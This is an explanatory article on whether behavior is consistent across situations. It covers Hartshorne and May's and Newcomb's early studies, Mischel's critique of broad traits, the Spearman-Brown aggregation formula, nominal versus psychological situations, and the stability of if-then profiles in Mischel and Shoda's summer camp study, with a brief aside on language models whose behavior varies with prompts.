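# Nominal and psychological situations, and if-then profiles of behavior

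## What did inconsistent behavior seem to show about traits?

When researchers record people's behavior, they find that how someone acts in one situation is a poor guide to how that person acts in another. This conflicts with the common expectation that someone described as honest, shy or short-tempered will be so at work, at home and among strangers. Many psychologists took the inconsistency as evidence against personality traits. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) replied that a person's behavior changes from situation to situation in a stable pattern. They argued that the pattern appears once researchers define situations by what they mean to the person (being teased, being warned) and not by place or activity (playground, dining hall).

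The same puzzle now arises for language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text and, in the cases discussed here, usually trained further to act as assistants. A model's behavior can change a good deal with the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies as input. A model may also take on a different persona, the character it presents by default or because a prompt asks for one. It is unclear whether a system that changes this much has traits of its own.

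The dispute is about broad traits, which are tendencies to show more or less of some behavior than other people do across many kinds of situation. A sociable person talks less at a funeral than at a party, as nearly everyone does, and this doesn't count against the trait. Krahé, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, uses the term "absolute consistency" for the idea that a person's behavior should stay constant everywhere, and notes that even defenders of traits reject it as a straw man. They expect people to keep the same rank relative to one another. If one guest talks more than another at the party, that guest should also talk more at the funeral, even though both talk less there.

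Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which people keep the same rank order on a behavior from one situation to another. Researchers measure it by scoring the same people in situations A and B and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means that people's standing in A almost completely predicts their standing in B. At 0, standing in A does not help predict standing in B, and a negative correlation means that people high in A tend to be low in B.

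### Cheating schoolchildren and talkative campers

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the first large test in 1928. By Krahé's account, more than 10,000 schoolchildren took part. The researchers gave them chances to cheat, steal and lie, apparently without any risk of discovery, and unobtrusively recorded what they did. They used several tests for each kind of dishonesty. For example, a child might have the chance to take money at a party, during play or in a classroom. The correlations between tests ran from −.003 to .312. In *Character and Consistency*, a philosopher's review of this literature, Doris (2002) quotes Hartshorne and May's conclusion that honesty is no "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

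A year later Theodore Newcomb published a study of extraversion and introversion in 51 boys across 21 situations at a summer camp. He collected daily records of specific behaviors, such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals and what percentage of the time he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about .14, and the most common value was zero (Mischel, 2004, *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*). The result shocked Newcomb, who later left the subject for social psychology. Other researchers found similar correlations over the next fifty years or so.

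Gordon Allport, one of the founders of trait psychology, objected in 1937 that such correlations did not support the conclusions Hartshorne and May had drawn from them. As Krahé explains the argument, a researcher who treats lying and stealing as signs of one trait must assume that they belong together for every child in the sample. But a child may lie to escape punishment and have no reason to steal because he has plenty of pocket money. Calling that child inconsistent shows only that he and the researcher group behaviors differently. Allport also objected that a correlation describes a group. If two children out of four change a great deal between situations and the other two hardly change, the rank order can shift enough to make the correlation low, even though half the group behaved consistently.

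Both points seem right, but neither supports the idea of a broad honesty trait. If lying and stealing mean different things to different children, then a single scale from honest to dishonest describes them poorly, which is close to what Hartshorne and May had concluded. Allport's criticism does show, however, that children who don't share a common honesty scale may still have lasting character. Psychologists mostly ignored his criticism for decades and continued to do correlational studies.

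### What Mischel's 1968 book claimed

In 1968, Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a review of the evidence in many areas of personality. In Doris's reconstruction, Mischel argued that broad traits imply substantial consistency of behavior, that nobody had demonstrated this consistency, and that the usual conception of traits was therefore "untenable". Mischel made an exception for some areas of intellectual functioning.

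The best-remembered number in Mischel's book is the "personality coefficient", his phrase for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers repeatedly find when they use a questionnaire score to predict behavior measured in some other way. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes the passage in which he coined it. Newcomb had instead correlated behavior with behavior. The two kinds of correlation can be low for different reasons (a questionnaire may simply be bad), but in the argument that followed, people tended to treat them as a single criticism.

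Mischel later wrote that most personality psychologists took his 1968 book as an attempt to abolish their field by treating the person as trivial and the situation as all-powerful. The "person versus situation" debate followed in the 1970s and early 1980s. The two camps argued over whether the person or the situation explained more of the variance in behavior, as if a larger share for one had to mean a smaller share for the other. Mischel himself described the book's message as being that researchers had been looking for stability in the wrong places.

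An interested party wrote that description 36 years later, but the original text supports its main point. Doris cites a page near the start of the book where Mischel grants that experience and genetic makeup produce "vast individual differences among people", so Mischel was not denying personality. But the book did attack broad traits, as the strong word "untenable" shows.

The small correlations have since come to look less damaging to the case for traits. Funder, who sided with traits, points out that critics later raised the supposed upper limit from .30 to .40, that famous experiments on the power of situations have effects of about the same size, and that correlations in this range allow a correct prediction between two outcomes 65 to 70 percent of the time. If half of the people fall on each side of the dividing line, the rate of correct guesses is one half plus half the correlation,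 so a correlation of .30 gives 65 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Newcomb's .14 gives 57 percent, which is better than chance but a weak basis for describing someone's character.

Funder thinks the debate ended long ago, with the reality of traits established. Doris, writing seven years earlier, still thought Mischel's basic argument was a good one. They disagree partly about what counts as a trait. Doris means "robust" traits, which a person can be expected to show across a wide variety of relevant situations, including those that make the behavior difficult. Many psychologists would accept a tendency that modestly raises the odds of a behavior, which falls well short of Doris's standard.

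If the data are this weak, why do people feel so sure of one another's characters? Krahé calls this clash between intuition and findings the "consistency paradox", and reports that even personality psychologists went on trusting the intuition. Doris suggests that most people see their acquaintances on few occasions and in few settings, and that daily life is fairly repetitive, so a colleague may seem consistent in good part because the office stays the same.

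### Four parts of a score

Splitting behavior into parts makes the debate easier to follow. Suppose that several people each go through the same situations. How much of a behavior a person shows in one situation depends on the person's average across all the situations, the situation's average across all the people, a person-by-situation interaction, and noise. The interaction is the amount by which the person's behavior in that situation differs from what we would expect from the two averages. Noise is chance fluctuation and measurement error.

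An observer could count how many sharp remarks two hypothetical people, Ann and Ben, each make in a week toward people they have power over, people who have power over them, and equals.

| | People below them | People above them | Equals | Individual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Situation average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ann and Ben have the same average, so there is no difference between individuals in overall sharpness. The three situations have the same average as well, so no situation provokes more sharp remarks than another. And yet the numbers vary. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, gives the formula for what is left:

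$$\text{interaction} = x_{ij} - P_i - S_j + M$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of person $i$ in situation $j$, $P_i$ is that person's average, $S_j$ is that situation's average and $M$ is the average of all the scores. Ann's interaction is 6 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 2 with people below her and 2 − 4 − 4 + 4 = −2 with people above her. Ben's values are the reverse. If there is no noise in the table, all of its variation is interaction. A researcher who looked only at averages would correctly report that Ann and Ben are equally sharp-tongued, but would miss that Ann is sharper with subordinates and Ben with superiors.

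With only one score in each cell, the formula gives the sum of interaction and noise, and the two can't be separated using the table alone. Perhaps Ann just had a bad week with the trainees. To find out, someone has to count again the next week and see whether the 6 and the 2 appear in the same cells again.

The interaction term can be large in real data. Lakey reports the classic case, a questionnaire by Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt that asked people how anxious they would be in particular situations, such as setting off on a long car trip, speaking to a large group or being summoned by the police. Across 22 samples, interactions accounted for 17 percent of the variance in anxiety, individual averages for 8 percent and situation averages for 7 percent. Later work applied the same analysis to the five most widely used traits (neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness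 and openness). Among Dutch and Italian students, each of the three sources accounted for about 12 percent of the variance. The debate over person versus situation therefore left out a source of variation at least as large as either.

Endler and Hunt adapted the method from the theory of test reliability, where the "situations" are the items of a test. If one person scores high on item 3 and low on item 7 while another does the opposite, in that theory the discrepancy counts as measurement error because it makes people harder to rank overall. Lakey credits Endler and Hunt with seeing that the same quantity, calculated the same way, could be worth studying in its own right.

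### What averaging recovers, and what it throws away

In the most influential defense of broad traits, the psychologist Seymour Epstein accepted the low correlations but attributed them to small samples of behavior. He argued in 1979 that a single act in a single situation, like a student's answer to a single test question, is influenced by too many other things to be a good measure. Averaging behavior over many occasions should reveal stable differences between people. In his data, measures of several kinds of response became more reliable as he averaged over more occasions.

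A formula from the early 1900s, the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts how large the gain should be. Standardize the scores within each situation, so that differences between situation averages drop out. Of the variance that remains, suppose that a share $r$ comes from individual averages and the other $1 - r$ from interaction and noise. If only the individual average carries over from one situation to the next, $r$ is also the correlation between any two situations. Now average each person over $k$ situations. The individual part survives whole. Interaction and noise push a person up in some situations and down in others, so they partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to $(1 - r)/k$. The expected correlation between this average and the same people's average over $k$ fresh situations of the same kind is then

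$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1 - r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

For Newcomb's camp, $r$ is .14 and $k$ is 21:

$$R_{21} = \frac{21 \times .14}{1 + 20 \times .14} = \frac{2.94}{3.80} \approx .77$$

The correlation of .14, which seemed to rule out extraversion as a trait, rises to a predicted .77 when behavior is averaged over the 21 situations. With ten situations it would be .62, and with fifty, .89. The formula behind these predictions treats the situations as interchangeable, which they surely were not. Still, the .77 is a reason not to take .14 to mean that the boys did not differ. Over the whole summer, some of them probably did talk more than others and would have done so again in a similar summer.

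The correlations of .14 and .77 measure different things, though, so the second is not a corrected value of the first. The .77 doesn't help a counselor predict whether a certain boy will talk at breakfast tomorrow. On the same assumptions, a boy's average over all 21 situations would correlate only about .33 with his behavior in one new situation. Averaging over more situations could raise that to at most the square root of .14, or about .37, which is the correlation if his long-run average were known perfectly. It would help the counselor to know how this boy behaves at breakfast in particular, but the average doesn't preserve that information.

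Mischel and Shoda compare the procedure to studying climate while ignoring weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who stopped there would understand little about what makes the weather change and would have given up on forecasting it. The comparison is fair to both sides, since climates are real and people have good reasons to ask about them. An employer choosing someone for a ten-year post may care more about the person's average behavior than about their behavior on any particular day.

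Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested how well averaging works in ordinary life. For six weeks, 42 students at the University of Illinois wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day. At each alarm, they filled in a form about their feelings and current activity, producing 3,512 reports, or about 84 per student. Diener and Larsen then compared being with people against being alone, novel situations against typical ones, and work against recreation. The figures for work and recreation, where each student's average is based on about 28 occasions per situation, show the range of results.

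| Students' reports of | Work–recreation correlation, averaged over occasions | Estimate for single occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .98 | .67 |
| Negative feelings | .81 | .13 |
| Positive feelings | .77 | .11 |
| Physical activity | .54 | .04 |
| Feeling sociable | .01 | .00 |

Both columns are corrected for unreliable measurement. Diener and Larsen calculated the right-hand values from the averages, using a formula for undoing aggregation, so the gap between the columns largely results from the formula and does not independently confirm it. The main finding is in the left-hand column, which shows that Epstein was right about moods and satisfaction with life. Students who felt better than others at work also felt better than others at play. However, the data are self-reports, and a settled opinion of one's own life is among the easiest things to report consistently.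 Physical activity, which is closer to what Newcomb counted, was less consistent.

More recent data suggest that single moments can carry more information than these estimates imply. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between persons accounted for 48 percent of the variance in momentary extraversion and 58 percent in momentary agreeableness. These figures cover all sampled moments, whereas Diener and Larsen chose contrasting situations. About half of the variation still lay within persons.

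Diener and Larsen were wary of their own method of correlating averages. A correlation between averages may be large because the underlying connection is strong or only because the researcher averaged over many occasions, so studies that average over different numbers of occasions are hard to compare. They also warned that averaging removes other influences on behavior along with the errors, which can help or hinder depending on the research question. They did not think the low single-occasion correlations supported the extreme view that people have no consistency at all, since virtually all the correlations were above zero.

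Unlike the other rows, the sociability row shows almost no correlation between work and recreation (.01), even with nearly thirty occasions averaged in each situation. Noise is a poor explanation, because the students' averages were fairly reliable within each situation. Their feelings of sociability on odd-numbered days correlated .82 with those on even-numbered days at work, and .80 in recreation. So the students' ranking was fairly dependable within each situation, but their ranking at work didn't predict their ranking in recreation. An interaction between person and situation would produce this pattern, as with Ann and Ben, and averaging across situations would discard it. The rankings were less stable over a longer period. Between the first three weeks and the second three, the corrected correlation was .64 in recreation and only .29 at work. The data also came from 42 students describing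 a feeling. To learn whether visible behavior has this kind of structure, researchers needed to watch the same people meet the same situations repeatedly, which Mischel and Shoda and their colleagues later did at another summer camp.

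## What is the difference between a nominal and a psychological situation?

A researcher defines a nominal situation by an outward label, such as a place or an activity, and a psychological situation by the features that influence how the person in it thinks, feels or acts. Mischel and Shoda give woodworking, arithmetic tests, dining halls and school playgrounds as examples of nominal situations. Researchers before the camp study had mostly used nominal situations, following the timetable so that lunch was one situation and free play another. "A peer is teasing the child" is a psychological situation, and it can occur at the workbench, at lunch or on the playground.

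A feature is active for an individual if its presence or absence changes what that individual does. Mischel and Shoda call such features "active psychological ingredients". Some affect nearly everyone, and others only a few people. In one of their examples, a woman becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, while a man is happier alone and becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. She will be the irritable one in an office where colleagues rarely start a conversation, and he will be in a chatty office. Like Ann and Ben, the two might still have the same average.

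Mischel and Shoda argue that findings about psychological situations generalize further than findings about nominal ones. Suppose a boy is reliably more aggressive than other children during woodworking. Knowing this helps whoever runs the workshop, but it doesn't help much in predicting how he will behave at a swimming lesson, or at another camp that has no workshop. Mischel and Shoda point out that this limit remains even if the pattern is highly stable. But if the boy is aggressive because other children tease him while he works, the finding may apply wherever children tease him.

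### Two children in two places

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. When a peer teases child A, the probability that A responds aggressively is .6. When an adult warns A, it is only .1. For child B the probabilities are .2 and .5. Suppose that teasing makes up 80 percent of the encounters on the playground and warnings make up the other 20 percent, while in the dining hall the proportions are the reverse. A's rate of aggression on the playground is then

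$$.8 \times .6 + .2 \times .1 = .50$$

and the other rates follow in the same way.

| | When a peer teases | When an adult warns | On the playground | In the dining hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | .60 | .10 | .50 | .20 |
| Child B | .20 | .50 | .26 | .44 |

Children A and B each react to teasing in the same way on the playground and in the dining hall. But an observer who records only places will find that A is almost twice as aggressive as B on the playground and less than half as aggressive in the dining hall. By the usual measure, this reversal in rank order counts as inconsistency.

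The figures for the places also depend on conditions that may change. If $m$ is the share of encounters that consist of teasing, A's rate is $.1 + .5m$ and B's is $.5 - .3m$. The rates are equal, at .35, when $m$ is one half, so A is more aggressive wherever teasing makes up more than half of the encounters, and B is more aggressive wherever it makes up less. Suppose a stricter counselor takes over the playground next month and the share of teasing falls to 30 percent. A's rate drops to .25 and B's rises to .41, reversing their order on the playground. A researcher who had recorded "aggressive on the playground" as a fact about A would have to withdraw it. The two left-hand columns of the table would still be correct, and they could also be used to predict the children's rates in a place where nobody has observed them. At a swimming dock with 60 percent teasing, A's rate should be .40 and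 B's .32.

To make the prediction for the dock, however, someone must find out how often children tease one another there, whereas anyone can see that it is a dock. As long as the mixture of encounters in a place stays the same, the place name predicts behavior well and is easier to use. The example also assumes that teasing has the same effect everywhere. If A minds it more in front of a full dining hall, the audience is another active feature, and a profile that leaves it out will give wrong predictions.

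### How the camp researchers chose their situations

Mischel and Shoda warn that switching to smaller or more psychological-sounding units doesn't guarantee better results. If the features matter to researchers but are trivial to the people they study, there is no reason to expect behavior to vary meaningfully with those features. The resulting profiles would be unstable, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the people have no stable pattern.

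The camp researchers therefore began with how people at the camp described one another. In a preliminary study, they selected children who were clear examples of the kinds of behavior that stood out at the camp. They asked other children and staff to describe each child so fully that the listener would know the child as well as they did. The researchers tape-recorded these descriptions and coded them for phrases that limited a statement to certain circumstances, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They then used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group these phrases by similarity.

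The two features that emerged were the valence of the interaction (whether it was positive or negative for the child) and whether the child was dealing with an adult counselor or a peer. The researchers then looked for examples of each combination and settled on five that mattered to people at the camp, that observers could record objectively, and that came up often in many places and activities.

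| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Peer | Teases, provokes or threatens the child | Starts friendly contact |
| Adult | Warns the child; gives the child "time out" (a temporary ban from the group's activity) | Praises the child |

The method draws on the knowledge of people who had lived with these children, which is a better start than a researcher's guess. But it finds only the features that people mention, and they may mention what is easy to see or put into words. It also gives one list for the whole camp, which would leave out an active feature for a child who is upset mainly by losing games.

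Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007), in *What Modifies the Expression of Personality Tendencies?*, asked 77 college students to complete sentences such as "I'm most likely to be emotional when ___" for 50 adjectives. They sorted the more than 7,000 situations the students described into four broad domains: locations, associations, activities and passively experienced processes. Nominal situations consist of locations and activities. The students therefore thought that places affected how they behaved, and for some of them this may well be true. A church can be an active feature for a believer who feels the presence of God there. A place name marks a merely nominal situation when a researcher uses it without knowing whether the place itself or something that happens there affects the behavior.

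### What people encounter and how they interpret it

Later researchers have drawn a finer distinction between cues, characteristics and classes of situations. Cues are the objective elements of a situation, including who is there, where it is and what is going on. Characteristics are the psychological qualities people perceive in a situation, such as being threatening or sociable. Classes are groups of situations that share cues or characteristics, such as professional or stressful situations. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* illustrates cues and characteristics with a conference room. The room, the colleagues and the presentation are cues. One person may perceive the occasion as stressful and another as full of opportunity.

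A nominal situation is usually a cue or a bundle of cues. The camp's five situations aren't clearly nominal or psychological, because "adult" is a cue but "teases" already involves some interpretation of a peer's behavior.

People can differ in which situations they actually encounter (contact) and in how they interpret them (construal), and a list of situations shows neither difference. Two drivers in the same traffic jam have the same contact, but they differ in construal if one feels trapped and the other enjoys the music. The psychologist Henry Murray drew a similar distinction in 1938, using the word "press" for the power of something in the environment to affect a person. As Saucier and colleagues explain it, alpha press is that power as an impartial scientific observer would find it, and beta press is that power as the person interprets it.

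Each difference could mislead an observer at the invented camp. The playground calculation assumed that both children meet the same mixture of encounters. Suppose instead that B is popular, so only 40 percent of B's encounters there are teasing and the other 60 percent are warnings. B's rate of aggression would then be .38 instead of .26. The increase comes entirely from contact, since B's reactions are the same as before. To see the effect of construal, suppose that children bump into A by accident in the lunch line, and that A takes half of these bumps as teasing. If A reacts aggressively to those with probability .6 and to the rest with probability .1, an observer who records each one as an "accidental bump" will see aggression after 35 percent of them. Mischel and Shoda describe a similar case in which an adolescent interprets milk spilled on him in a cafeteria line as teasing.

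It is hard to tell contact from construal using only people's own descriptions. Sherman (2011), in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior*, lists ten situations drawn at random from several hundred that students had described, and two of them are midterm exams. In both cases the student gave a top rating to the chance to demonstrate intellectual ability. The first exam's other top ratings were that it allowed the expression of ambition and could be emotionally arousing, while the second's were that it included intellectual stimuli and was simple and clear-cut. The second exam may have been easier, or whoever took it may have been calmer, and the ratings are compatible with either explanation.

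Researchers have tried several ways of separating nominal from psychological situations. Some ask outsiders to rate a situation from the participant's written account and treat the gap between the outsiders' ratings and the participant's as construal. This is imperfect because the participant chose what to write down. Others get ratings from someone else who was present, which removes that problem but adds that person's construal. A third method is to put everyone in the same situation. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* combines a laboratory study that did this, in which 189 people took part in six weekly online group discussions, with a study of 1,596 people in daily life. In both studies, people's perceptions of a situation had small or medium associations with their thoughts, feelings and behavior at that moment, and the researchers conclude that construal is a primary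 driver of the connection.

The laboratory result supports that conclusion less strongly than it might seem to. Contact was only roughly constant, because the discussions moved from friendly topics to contentious ones and no two conversations go exactly alike. In the daily-life study, the connections also varied with who people were with, where they were and what they were doing, and some reversed direction. So the cues still add information even when we know how someone perceives a situation.

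### Who decides what the situation is?

If construal matters this much, it is not obvious whose description of a situation a researcher should use. Saucier and colleagues use a three-level scheme that Jack and Jeanne Block proposed in 1981. The first level covers physical and biological features, which a machine could in principle record. The second covers consensual features, which members of a group would agree on, such as that an event is a funeral and not a party. The third covers subjective features, which may exist for only one person. They apply the scheme to four elderly men playing dominoes outside a café in New York. It is a rainy afternoon and the men are sitting at a small table (physical). Anyone passing would call it a friendly gathering (consensual). One man is getting cold, another is afraid that his wife will be angry if he is late for dinner, and a third is thinking about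 his stocks (subjective).

Sherman agrees with the psychologists Seth Wagerman and David Funder that the consensual level is the most useful one for psychological research. On this view, a situation has psychological properties that don't depend on the perceptions of any one person in it. For example, a lecture contains intellectual stimuli even if a particular student is bored. This lets researchers describe a situation without first asking the person whose behavior they are studying. Mischel and Shoda put more weight on the individual. In their theory, what counts as a situation depends partly on what its features have come to mean to the perceiver, so the observing scientist can't define it alone. They also include internal situations, such as being sad or lonely.

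Mischel and Shoda's own camp study nevertheless used something close to the consensual level. A peer's teasing counted as teasing when an observer recorded it, regardless of how the child took it. This made sense because if the individual's perceptions completely defined situations, researchers would struggle to find the same situation twice. Mischel and Shoda note that a person who meets the same colleague in the same office on two days is never in quite the same psychological state, so the outward situation can never predict behavior perfectly. But an if-then profile, an individual's pattern of behavior over a set of situations, requires situations that recur, so researchers have to choose sensibly which differences between occasions to ignore.

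### Are people more consistent when situations are more similar?

If psychological features influence behavior, a person should behave more consistently across two situations that share many of them than across two that share few. Early attempts to confirm this often failed. Charles Lord reported in 1982 that the similarity of situations, as rated by people in general, did not predict how consistently individuals behaved conscientiously across them. Shoda, Mischel and their colleague Jack Wright wrote in 1993 that researchers had "often expected but rarely attained" a link between similarity and consistency. When they compared situations by the competencies they demand, they found that people behaved more consistently across situations with more similar demands.

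Sherman describes two laboratory studies that Michael Furr and David Funder published in 2004. In the first, participants twice spent five minutes on a couch with a stranger of the opposite sex. The two situations were outwardly identical, yet people who saw them as more alike behaved more consistently. In the second, Furr and Funder counted situations as more similar if the participant had the same partner or the same kind of task in both, instead of relying on participants' perceptions. They again found more consistent behavior across similar situations. They thought the effect was strong enough to be close to a law of human behavior.

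The first study has a weakness. Someone who behaved differently in two conversations on the same couch might afterward judge the later one to have been a different sort of situation, so the behavior would explain the perception rather than the reverse. The second study avoids this problem because the experimenters controlled the partner and the task. But partner and task are also cues, so the second study shows that outward similarity can predict consistency too.

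Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010), in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, studied this question in the daily lives of 202 students. On each of four visits to the laboratory, students wrote on an index card what they had been doing at a set time the day before. They then described the situation by sorting 81 statements into nine categories, from extremely uncharacteristic to extremely characteristic. One statement was that the context could cause anxiety. Each category held a fixed number of statements, so students couldn't call everything characteristic. They sorted another 67 statements to describe their own behavior. Afterward, four research assistants read each card and rated the situation on the same 81 statements.

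For any two of a student's situations, Sherman and colleagues correlated the two sets of 81 ratings to measure how similar the situations were, and the two sets of 67 ratings to measure how consistently the student had behaved. Consistency here meant that the behaviors most and least typical of the student in one situation were also the most and least typical in the other. Newcomb measured a different kind of consistency, whether a boy kept his rank among other boys. A student could be consistent in Sherman and colleagues' sense while moving up and down in rank relative to others.

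The average consistency was .41. Part of that is due to behavior people have in common, since nearly everyone often appears relaxed and rarely tries to sabotage anything. Across all possible pairs of behavior descriptions, including pairs from different students, the average was .23. A student's four situations were also somewhat more alike than randomly paired ones, with correlations of .33 against .20 by the students' own ratings and .52 against .45 by the assistants' ratings. Some consistency in ordinary life may therefore come from being in similar situations, because people choose many of their situations and return to the same ones through routine.

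Students whose situations were more similar behaved more consistently. The correlation between average similarity and average consistency was .66 when the students rated similarity themselves (about 44 percent of the variance in consistency between students) and .33 when the assistants rated it (about 11 percent). When the researchers used both sets of ratings to predict consistency, the assistants' ratings added almost nothing, with a standardized coefficient of .06.

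The difference between .66 and .33 may not come only from construal, although Sherman and colleagues emphasize the individual's own point of view. The students described the situation and their behavior one after the other, at the same sitting. A student who sorted the statements carelessly would get low similarity and low consistency, and one who sorted them much the same way every time would get high values for both. The .66 therefore probably overstates the effect of similarity. The .33 avoids this problem, at least in its measure of situations, so it is the safer evidence that similarity matters. The assistants also had far less information, often a single line on a card, so their weaker prediction may reflect missing information about what happened as well as missing knowledge of how the student saw it.

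Sherman and colleagues also compared the six possible pairs of situations for each student, checking whether the student had behaved more consistently in the more similar pairs. The correlation between similarity and consistency averaged .63 within students and was positive for over 87 percent of them. This reduces the worry about sorting habits, because a general habit of careless or repetitive sorting can't easily explain why one pair of a student's situations differs from another. A good mood on a particular day still could, if it affected how the student described both the situation and the behavior. The result for any one student is also unreliable, because it rests on only six pairs.

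Even among students whose situations were equally similar, those who described themselves as calm, conservative and ethically consistent tended to behave more consistently. *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior* describes a related pattern at work, where employees whose conscientiousness and agreeableness varied less from one survey to the next were also more consistent in organizational citizenship behavior (contributions beyond formal duties, such as helping colleagues). How consistently they perceived their situations statistically explained part of this connection.

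These studies are good evidence against the idea that behavior varies haphazardly from one situation to another. They give less direct support to the claim that psychological definitions work better than nominal ones. To test that claim, researchers would need to measure both nominal and psychological similarity for the same pairs of situations, get the behavior data from a separate source, and see which kind of similarity better predicts consistency. Sherman and colleagues instead compared two raters using the same psychological statements, and Furr and Funder's second study measured similarity by partner and task alone.

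## Do people have stable if-then profiles?

To find out whether if-then profiles last, Mischel, Shoda and their colleagues repeatedly observed the same children in the same kinds of situation at a residential summer camp. Mischel describes the project as a follow-up to Newcomb's study, done more than half a century later with video cameras and computers.

The camp ran a treatment program for children aged 7 to 13 with behavior problems, particularly aggression and poor self-regulation. Mischel and Shoda report that observers watched the children closely but unobtrusively for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child, or about four hours a day. The observers recorded behaviors such as verbal aggression, compliance and whining in each of the five situations the researchers had chosen beforehand, from a peer's teasing to an adult's praise.

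The result was much like Newcomb's by the traditional measure. A child's rank in aggression when peers teased did not strongly predict the child's rank when adults gave warnings or when peers were friendly. Defining situations psychologically therefore didn't produce the broad consistency earlier researchers had looked for. Mischel and Shoda's claim was instead about the shape of each child's profile.

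### How to calculate profile stability

An if-then profile has an elevation (its average height) and a shape (its pattern of rises and falls). Profile stability is the correlation between a person's profile in one sample of occasions and their profile in another. An invented camper, Cara, shows how the calculation works.

The researchers first divide the occasions into two samples that don't overlap. In the first sample, they work out how often Cara is verbally aggressive in each situation. They then standardize each rate by subtracting the average rate of all the children in that situation and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the children differ. A score of 0 means Cara is average for the camp in that situation, and a score of 1 means she is one standard deviation above average.

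| Situation | Cara's rate | Camp average | Standard deviation | Standardized score, first sample | Standardized score, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer teases | 50% | 40% | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Adult warns | 40% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Adult gives time out | 50% | 30% | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Peer makes friendly contact | 5% | 10% | 10 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adult praises | 5% | 5% | 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

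Cara is most often aggressive after teasing and time out, but those situations provoke other children too. Compared with the rest of the camp, she stands out for her aggression when adults warn her. Standardizing removes each situation's average effect, so the profile shows only how Cara differs from the other children.

The last step is to correlate the two columns of standardized scores. If $z_{j1}$ and $z_{j2}$ are Cara's scores in situation $j$ in the first and second samples, and $\bar z_1$ and $\bar z_2$ are her averages over the five situations, then

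$$r = \frac{\sum_j (z_{j1}-\bar z_1)(z_{j2}-\bar z_2)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (z_{j1}-\bar z_1)^2 \, \sum_j (z_{j2}-\bar z_2)^2}}$$

Cara's averages are 0.6 and 0.5, and the formula gives 3.0/√(3.7 × 3.5), or about .83. Because the formula subtracts her averages, her elevation doesn't affect the result. Adding one point to every score in a column would make Cara much more aggressive but leave the correlation at .83.

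### Why a broad trait predicts a correlation of zero

If aggression depends only on a broad trait, the situation's average effect and noise, then standardizing removes the situation's effect and subtracting the child's own average removes the trait, leaving only noise. The noise in the first sample is unrelated to the noise in the second, so the children's correlations should vary by chance around a mean of zero. Mischel and Shoda tested this prediction.

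The same reasoning connects profile stability with the older measure. Let $p$ be the share of the variance in standardized scores that comes from individual averages, $i$ the share from person-by-situation interaction, and $e$ the share from noise, so that $p + i + e = 1$. Then

$$\text{consistency across situations} = p$$
$$\text{consistency within one situation over time} = p + i$$
$$\text{profile stability} \approx \frac{i}{i + e}$$

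A pure broad-trait model sets $i$ to zero, which makes profile stability zero however large $p$ is. The equations also explain why stable profiles go with lower cross-situational consistency, a result that Mischel and Shoda cite from Shoda's earlier work. If noise stays the same, a larger share of variance for the interaction means a smaller share for individual averages.

Behavior can therefore be fairly predictable within each situation even when consistency across situations is low. If $p$ is .14, as at Newcomb's camp, and profile stability is .47, then $i$ is about .40. Children's ranks in one situation would then correlate only .14 with their ranks in a different situation, but .54 with their ranks in the same situation on later occasions.

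### What the camp data showed

The mean correlations were above zero for all four behaviors that the researchers could test across the five situations. The profiles might have reflected only a difference between pleasant and unpleasant encounters, so the researchers repeated the analysis with just the three negative situations.

| Behavior | Mean profile stability, five situations | Mean profile stability, three negative situations |
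|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |

The researchers couldn't calculate the first figure for physical aggression because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise, so the children barely differed in that situation.

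For verbal aggression and compliance, the second analysis is more impressive than the first. Teasing, a warning and time out are all unpleasant, but the children differed consistently in which of the three triggered these behaviors. The result for whining is much weaker. Its correlation fell from .28 to .08, so any stability in the whining profiles may have been mostly a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant encounters. Mischel and Shoda claim fine distinctions only for a significant portion of the children, and only for aggression and compliance.

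Two children illustrate the method. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when a peer was friendly. The correlation between this child's two profiles was .89. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to others, when a peer was friendly, and not particularly aggressive when an adult gave a warning. The correlation between this child's two profiles was .49.

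### How far the camp result can be trusted

A correlation over five points is very noisy. If the scores were random and normally distributed, such correlations would have a standard deviation of .5. About one child in five would reach child 28's .49 by chance, and about one in fifty would reach child 9's .89. With three points, about one in seven would reach .9. A single child's coefficient, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether that child has a stable profile.

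The mean over many children varies much less by chance. In a group of 50, for example, luck would typically move the mean only about .07 from zero, so a value of .47 would be very hard to explain as chance. The camp study is good evidence that children in general have some stable shape to their profiles, though it doesn't reliably identify which children do.

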